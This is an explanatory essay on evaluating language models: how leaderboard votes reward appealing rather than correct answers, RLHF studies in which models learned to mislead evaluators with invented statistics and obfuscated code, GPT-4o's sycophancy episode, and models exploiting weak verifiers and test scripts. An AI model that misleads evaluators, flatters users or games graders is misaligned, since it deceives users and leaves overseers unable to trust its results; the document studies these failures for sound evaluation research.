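A developer who wants a model to win more votes can make its answers more accurate or more appealing, and making them more appealing may be easier. Using the win-rate formula with the values from the mathematics audit, 1 more point of accuracy adds 0.24 points to a model's win rate. Winning 1 more point of the non-discriminative pairs adds 0.77 points, about three times as much.

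Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Votes can rank models fairly well by accuracy if accurate models also tend to write better-looking answers, but that link weakens when developers work on appearance directly. Developers have good reason to do this because, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out, rankings affect which models people use, and through that a company's publicity, funding and revenue.

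Developers can build models that people prefer in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model. Developers can also train on feedback from a product's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Or they can show voters several versions of a model and release the one that does best. This can favor appealing answers even if nobody trains on the votes.

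### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with checkable answers to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. QuALITY asks questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

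For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments for answers to such questions and the other on 38,716 Arena preferences. For APPS, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The earlier function that sorts a list and takes the second entry would earn the full reward if neither test contained a repeated number.

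This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts better than correctness did. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Results on the full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and 10 students with Python experience for APPS. The readers could see the whole text and had 3 minutes per answer. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups judged one answer at a time, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

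| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column gives the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the first set-up, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, partly because "not sure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was correct.

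Readers used their full 3 minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540), so the evaluators' mistakes did not increase because they made less effort. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which is too many for a few gullible people to account for the result.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject because they relied on irrelevant evidence or switched sides partway through. After RLHF, the arguments supported one side throughout, using invented statistics or selected passages.

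The faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which forced the student evaluators to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm.

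### The missing texts

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model had little chance of answering the QuALITY questions correctly. During training, the code cut each text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two choices and the argument to score, without any of the text.

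When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the reward model that had learned from Arena preferences, the trained model came to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively for a guess. This corresponds to the case in the earlier model of how voters decide where nobody checks the answer and votes depend only on appearance.

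They then fixed this one set-up by giving both models the full text, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they restored the shortened texts and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the original failure to improve.

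It is less clear that the missing information explains the reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the intended task better. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to it. But they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the run with the faults restored, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. Their definition also leaves out a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, though such a model could still mislead people.

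According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Judges in an earlier study on the same texts had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the limits. The paper's appendix does leave the text out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the text out of the list for the model in training, which did see a shortened version, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

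The human results are still valid measurements. Evaluators who had the full text accepted far more wrong answers after RLHF, which shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and the evaluator cannot recognize one. But this is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model can also earn approval by answering correctly.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, and nobody has repeated the experiment without these limits. But most of the descriptions were intact, and a reward that checks only two simple tests plausibly imitates how a hurried reviewer would judge a program.

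Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people accept the repaired model's wrong answers more often than they did before training. If acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would still fall, from about 24% to 20%, because the repaired model gives fewer wrong answers. But a user who got a wrong answer would be much more likely to believe it.

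### Training on Arena's requests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer gains from training on Arena data. They trained three versions of the same small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena and the rest from a general collection that included mathematics and code. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

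| Share of Arena examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 Elo points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to Arena-like requests.

The extra wins may not have come from style alone. A model trained on the mathematics and code requests people send to Arena may answer more of them correctly without learning anything that helps on MMLU. Of the requests sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. A model trained on the "strawberry" question may answer "three" without being any better at counting letters. Grading the ArenaHard answers that can be checked would show how much of the gain came from accuracy.

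In its reply to the paper, Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and contains no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of request, for the same reason that votes may stop tracking accuracy once developers build models to win them.

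### Choosing which version to publish

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 10 unreleased Google models on Arena and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected.

A developer who tests several versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score benefits from luck. If 50 equally good versions each get 3,000 votes, the standard error of each score is about 6 Elo points, and the highest score is on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the true value. Ties reduce the noise and therefore the advantage. Arena estimates the advantage in this case at about 11 points and says it disappears as new users vote on the published version.

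Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who could hide the lower score would still have benefited until enough new votes came in. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release based on internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

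New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally accurate, but the share of non-discriminative pairs they win varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will win 3.1 percentage points more of those pairs than a typical version. With the audit's values, that raises its overall win rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 17 Elo points. A 10-point lead in accuracy would raise it by the same amount.

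Choosing by votes can still improve accuracy somewhat. If the ten versions also vary in accuracy by 2 points, independently of style, choosing the one with the most votes raises accuracy by 0.9 points on average, compared with 3.1 points when choosing with an answer key.

Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, and that any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model. This is reasonable if the best model is the one people like most. On mathematics, though, people may prefer a version that explains its answers more attractively but solves the same number of problems correctly.

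How much developers gain from testing several versions depends on how much the versions differ, and outsiders rarely see the rejected ones. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated versions differed.

The two sides also dispute who could test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, describe an undisclosed policy that favored a few large developers. Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected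 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but not for a model tailored to voters' tastes.

Researchers have since begun to study these incentives directly. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt that treats a leaderboard as a game in which developers invest in training for the benchmark. Another 2026 paper examines how developers can benefit from entering copies of their own model.

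### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, and that version ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

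Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The version's answers in them were long, heavily formatted and full of emojis. In a statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it was updating its rules. Meta said it tested many kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name.

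With style control, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain just part of its lead over the public version. The emojis may have mattered little, since LMArena's analysis that month found that the number of emojis had almost no effect on votes. The rest of the lead could have come from tone, other unmeasured features, or better content.

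Without accuracy scores for the experimental version, we can't conclude from this case that tuning for votes failed to improve correctness. The Decoder reports that the public version scored 49 on an index of seven tests with known answers, 1 point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 32nd place on the leaderboard would have suggested much lower accuracy, although neighboring models there often had nearly equal scores.

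### User feedback in ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

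OpenAI's early assessment was that the use of ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which in some cases made the sycophancy worse, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

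An invented example shows how a useful signal, such as user approval, can make a wrong answer win. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a jacket costs $52. A reply that corrects the user scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while one that agrees scores 0 and 0.9. If the two signals have equal weight, the correct reply wins by 0.70 to 0.45. If correctness counts for 30% and approval for 70%, the agreeable reply wins by 0.63 to 0.58. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

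OpenAI's standard tests, including those for mathematics and coding, generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Chandna and colleagues treat feedback from users and from paid annotators as different problems, and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behavior in real products. Annotators usually have instructions and no stake in the conversation, whereas users, like Arena's visitors, rate replies to their own questions and may dislike being corrected.

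OpenAI did not report that the update made GPT-4o worse at mathematics or code. A sycophantic model can still give a wrong answer to a checkable question if the user suggests that answer, and a test that asks the question without suggesting an answer would miss this. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks at the time, and said it would add one.

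## Measuring correctness directly

On a deterministic task, a verifier (a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct) can mark each response without human votes. A model's accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right. Verifiers make mistakes too, and the kind of mistake depends largely on what they compare the response with.

| Verifier | What goes in | What comes out | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
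| Matching rules | Final answer and reference answer | Equal or not equal | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Language model with a reference answer | Question, response and reference answer | Match or no match | Rejects a correct answer that the reference leaves out |
| Unit tests | Program, test inputs and expected outputs | Pass or fail | Accepts a program whose fault the tests miss |
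| Proof checker | Formal statement and formal proof | Valid or invalid | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement |
| Language model without a reference | Question and response | Correct or incorrect | Accepts a convincing wrong answer |

### Matching an answer to a key

A rule-based matcher finds the final answer in a response and compares it with the reference answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) defines four degrees of strictness. An exact matcher accepts only an answer with the same characters as the reference, so it rejects "54.00" if the reference is "54". A looser one ignores spacing and typesetting commands. A numeric matcher reads both answers as numbers and allows a relative error of 0.0001. The most flexible version also treats 25% as equal to 0.25 and accepts the members of a set in any order.

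Symbolic matchers parse mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the use of one such matcher, Math-Verify, to check answers from Skywork, a family of reasoning models. A program extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning, parses it, and accepts it if the text is identical to the answer key. Otherwise, Math-Verify checks whether the two expressions are equivalent. Its results can still be wrong when the formatting is unusual or a problem has several answers.

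Matchers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they often reject right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three matchers on solutions from a strong reasoning model (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one difficult collection. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that matchers typically reject, such as "f(x)=2x" when the key has spaces around the equals sign, or an interval that ends in ∞ when the key has +∞.

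A matcher's settings can greatly affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. One matcher also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, as a relative tolerance of 0.0001 would allow.

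A matcher that rejects some correct answers can change a ranking if it does so more often for some models than for others. Huang and colleagues found that one matcher recognized about 92% of correct answers from two strong reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. Suppose a matcher recognizes 92% of model A's correct answers and 98% of model B's. If A is right 90% of the time and B 85%, A scores 82.8% and B scores 83.3%.

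### Grading with a reference answer

A language model can recognize many more ways of writing the same answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a grader the question, the response and the reference answer, and asked only whether the response matched the reference answer. They measured the grader's agreement with the correct marks using Scott's pi, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

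When grading answers to hard school-level mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Qwen3 1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference answer. The marks they were compared against came from Math-Verify, which makes some errors, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. On questions answered in words, good graders agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other. When frontier models judged those answers without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

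This method needs questions with one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they took from two multiple-choice tests, because many were too vague without the options or had several valid answers. The method also needs complete reference answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based grading of 624 answers wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly where the references were incomplete.

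Graders also don't always follow the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that many models then graded unreliably, because they relied on what they had learned in training. The same could happen with a correct key if a fact has changed since the grader's training.

The choice of grader matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite one language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems, and others that approved a response consisting only of a colon. A developer can catch the worst graders by testing them on answers known to be right or wrong. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a small OpenAI model with the answer key made no errors on 200 constructed science cases and accepted 2 wrong answers among 159 mathematics cases. The science cases were easy, since they included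 empty answers and bare option letters, but a grader that failed them would be unusable.

### Running the code

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a coding agent has to write patches for 500 real issues from Python projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and did not try to anticipate every wrong fix.

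Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, kept those that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original ones. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

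One task in the benchmark involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so twenty-five patches passed it even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text.

Estimates of the problem's size depend on how thoroughly researchers look for it. *UTBoost* (2025) found too few tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues later strengthened the tests for half of the 500. But stricter tests can also reject good patches by checking for details that the task didn't require. Yu and colleagues tried to remove such checks, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study of short programming exercises in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were really wrong. If the same were true here, about 10% of the passing patches would be wrong instead of 20%. *SWEPatchTest*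 (2026) therefore scores the tests that coding agents write on whether they both accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones.

Developers who need tests for hundreds of thousands of tasks often have language models write them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, had models write several programs for each task and took the most common output as the expected one. They chose the program that did best as the "golden" solution. To check the method, they applied it to 500 tasks that already had trusted tests, using 20 tests per task.

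With eight programs to choose from, the golden solutions failed 7.85% of the individual tests, and 15% of the solutions failed at least one. If the failures had been spread at random, about 80% of solutions would have failed at least one of their 20 tests, so most failures came from a few bad solutions. In a manual audit of 150 newly generated tasks, 12.7% of the golden solutions and 12.7% of the expected outputs were wrong. Nearly all the wrong outputs were empty, and Wu and colleagues then filtered out the tests that had them.

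### Checking proofs

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the rules. The formal statement can still differ from the problem someone meant to solve. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement written with ordinary subtraction in mind may mean something else. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. An expert therefore still has to read the statement, but doesn't have to check the proof.

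People write most proofs in ordinary language, and a language model's verdict on such a proof isn't guaranteed to be correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong proofs a judge rejects if it may reject at most 5% of correct ones. In the simpler method, a model judged each proof 16 times, and the share of "reject" votes decided the verdict. In the researchers' own method, a model first searched the proof for possible errors and then checked each one separately.

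| Proofs | gpt-oss-120b, voting | gpt-5-mini, voting | gpt-oss-120b, search and check | gpt-5-mini, search and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition | 38% | 58% | 70% | 83% |
| Hard2Verify, difficult mathematics | 69% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 36% | 43% | 58% | 60% |

Suppose that 10% of a batch of competition proofs are correct and that the judge rejects 5% of those. If it also rejects 38% of the wrong proofs, an expert must read about 6.9 accepted proofs on average to find a correct one. If it rejects 70% of the wrong proofs, the expert must read about 3.8.

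Nie and colleagues used weaker models to imitate problems beyond the judge's ability, so the strongest models of late 2026 should do better. But they chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they scored, which makes the rates somewhat optimistic. With stronger models, the search-and-check method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions remained valid after revision.

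### Judging without a reference

A judge with no answer key and no tests has to solve the problem itself or spot the error. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models judge 600 programs without running them. The majority verdict was correct for 82.2% of the programs, but for only 65.3% of the 98 on which the judges split four to three, so a close vote is a good reason to run the code. The panel included small models such as GPT-4o mini, and a stronger panel would probably make fewer errors.

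The judges' disagreement mostly disappeared when they saw each other's verdicts and reasons. Among 291 programs that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than unanimity before it.

Enlarging the panel has limited value because models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on mathematics, code and factual claims. In their simplest formula, the error rate of an unlimited number of judges is

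error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.6 for freely downloadable models from different families. With p = 0.8, even an unlimited panel would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. If the errors were independent, the panel's error would approach zero as the panel grew. The two graders in the Arena mathematics audit probably shared some errors too.

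### Accuracy and its margin of error

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 315 of 350 questions right has an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of questions. It doesn't account for verifier errors, which can be larger, or for differences between the questions and the work a buyer has in mind.

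Two models should answer the same questions, because the ones that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out. As before, x is the share that only A gets right and y the share that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is x − y, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √((x + y − (x − y)²) / n)

Suppose A leads by 5 points and 23% of the pairs are discriminative, as in the Arena mathematics audit. Then x is 14% and y is 9%, and the margin of error shrinks to 5 points at about 350 questions. If the models tended to fail on the same questions, so that only 9% of pairs were discriminative, about 135 questions would be enough.

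Votes carry much less information about the same gap. The earlier estimate of about 6,700 votes is 19 times the number of questions. It assumes voters who pick the correct answer in 74% of discriminative pairs and have no style preference. Nearly all of the difference is because voting reduces a 5-point lead to 1.2 points, 0.24 times its size. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the lead, so this reduction raises them by a factor of 17.

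The figure of 6,700 votes applies if every voter picks a winner. If 27.5% of votes were ties, as in the 2025 Arena data, and the lead stayed at 1.2 points, about 4,800 votes would be enough. With either method, a study of the minimum size would miss a true 5-point gap about half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. A study needs roughly 715 questions or 13,600 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

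Writing questions with answer keys costs more than collecting votes from volunteers, but evaluators can reuse the same questions to test every later model.

### Repeated attempts and unanswered questions

Models often give different answers when they try the same question again. Wu and colleagues report avg@8, the average success rate over eight attempts per problem. Another common measure, pass@8, is the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. One of their smaller models succeeded in 60.3% of attempts on a set of programming contest problems but solved 77.0% of the problems at least once.

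Which measure matters depends on whether the user can recognize a correct answer. A model with a 70% chance of solving any problem, independently each time, solves nearly every problem at least once in eight attempts but gets all eight right on only 6% of them. A model that always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the rest scores 70% whether the measure is a single attempt, at least one success in eight, or eight successes in eight. A programmer with good tests can find a correct attempt from the first model among the eight, while a shop that quotes a price once needs every attempt to be right. The confidence interval should treat each problem as one unit, because eight attempts at 100 problems are not 800 independent observations.

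Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, and plain accuracy counts this the same as a wrong answer. Reporting separate shares for correct, incorrect and declined answers shows the difference. Suppose that on 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%, but B is right on 83% of the questions it attempts, compared with 60% for A.

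Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead, because a model could score 100% by answering only the easiest question. In Remeli and Hardt's SimpleQA experiment, Claude models left 36% to 62% of the questions unanswered, so this measure would exclude much of the test.

A single score can combine the three shares by subtracting a penalty, λ, for each wrong answer. A then scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 50 − 10λ, so B is ahead whenever λ is greater than 1/3. The penalty also determines when a model should answer. Answering raises its expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1. A company that sends invoices without checking them might set λ well above 1.

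### Leaked, easy and exploitable tests

A model may have seen the test during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test. It reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In another study, further training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 edition of the AIME contest. Researchers still disagree about how much of this effect comes from leaked questions, but a gain that appears only on an old test is poor evidence that a model has improved at mathematics.

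Tests also become too easy to separate the best models. Two models with accuracies of 98% and 97% and independent errors differ on about 5% of questions. Shrinking the margin of error to the 1-point gap between them takes about 1,900 questions, and MATH-500 has 500. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level, because if 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%. *Theoria* (2026) avoided some of these mistakes by using a rechecked version of Humanity's Last Exam, which separates verified questions from revised and uncertain ones.

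The multiple-choice format can inflate test scores. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, and it was right 41% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to write the answer themselves, and several models changed rank. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* found a similar effect across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, with reasoning models especially good at working backward from the options. Removing the options makes such tests harder, but it also means dropping the questions that make no sense without them.

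A model can also exploit the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that repeatedly revised patches. On 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, it found a wrong patch that passed. In tool-use tests graded by scripts, 13 frontier models exploited grading flaws at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Accuracy is therefore subject to the same pressure as votes once developers have a reason to raise it. But a faulty test is easier to fix than voters' tastes. Fixing the tool-use grading scripts cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real successes.

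A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A verifier that checks only the final answer would accept the first calculation. Gupta and Joshi describe a more serious case from 2026, in which models had to find a logical rule but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

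A bad method that happens to produce the right answer does no harm to a user who needs only that answer. But the method may fail on the next problem, and a test with enough varied questions should reveal that. If the user also needs the reasoning, as in a proof or a lesson, someone has to check the steps.

### From marking answers to training on them

Developers had long used reward models trained on human preferences, but verifiers required fewer resources and seemed harder to exploit. The Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with a verifier, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on it.

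In the usual version, the model writes several answers to one question and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If two of eight answers to the jacket problem give $54, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct answers are 1.73 standard deviations above the average and the six wrong ones are 0.58 below it. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

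Random verifier errors do surprisingly little harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more damaging. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" was right 0.6% of the time, instead of 85.6%.

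A verifier can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail when it is used as a reward in training. Huang and colleagues trained a language-model verifier that recognized correct answers better than the general-purpose model it started from. When they used it as a reward, the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the rewards rose well above what GPT-4o's grading justified. A developer who trains a model against one verifier should therefore measure the model's accuracy with a different one.

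## Using correctness and preference together

An evaluator can measure separately which model is right more often and which one explains better. The evaluator first sorts the requests by whether they have a checkable answer. A verifier then grades every response to the checkable ones, and people compare only pairs in which both answers are correct. The evaluator reports accuracy and preference as two results. Requests without a checkable answer, such as requests for poems, go straight to voters.

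Voters should know that both answers are correct. Then they don't need to guess from the presentation which one is right, and a vote for the clearer explanation is a judgment about clarity. They also need a tie button, because two correct answers to a simple sum may be equally good. The verifier's mistakes still matter, because voters will assume that any wrong answer it accepts is correct.

### An example with 100 tasks

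Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 tasks, each with one right answer. Both are right on 60, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 10, so A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 70%. Suppose also that, in an ordinary vote on all 100 pairs of answers, voters pick the correct answer in 74% of the 30 discriminative pairs, where only one model is right, and prefer B in 60% of the other 70.

| Outcome | Tasks | Votes for A | Votes for B |
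|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Only A right | 20 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Only B right | 10 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Neither right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 45.4 | 54.6 |

B wins 54.6% of the votes and leads by about 32 Elo points, although A solves ten more tasks. In the win-rate formula, B's more popular style raises its share of the votes by 7 percentage points, and A's higher accuracy lowers it by 2.4.

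In the combined evaluation, A scores 80% on accuracy and B scores 70%, but voters prefer B's answer on 60% of the tasks that both models solve. A company that sends out invoices would choose A. A tutoring company would see from these results that it has to decide how many more wrong answers to accept in exchange for better explanations.

A hundred tasks are too few to be sure of either result. A's 10-point lead has a 95% margin of error of 10.6 points, and 36 votes out of 60 are compatible with a true preference for B from 48% to 72%. With 400 tasks in the same proportions, the margins shrink to about 5 and 6 points, and neither range includes a tie.

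The preference result covers only the tasks that both models solve, which are probably the easier ones. B might explain discounts better than A but be no better at explaining a hard proof. Comparisons on a leaderboard with many models are also uneven, because a strong model and a weak one both solve only easy tasks, while two strong models both solve some hard ones too. Evaluators can compare explanations on a fixed set of tasks that every model solves, but that set will contain few hard tasks.

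### A metric for each kind of request

Jung and colleagues propose a similar division for whole leaderboards. They built an interface in which users select the categories of Arena requests that matter to them, give some categories double weight and see how the ranking changes. They suggest also letting users choose a metric for each category, such as correctness for mathematics. The interface uses only win rates, because the Arena data contain votes but no correctness labels.

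A combined evaluation has to sort requests individually rather than by category, because only about a third of the requests tagged as mathematics had a definite answer.

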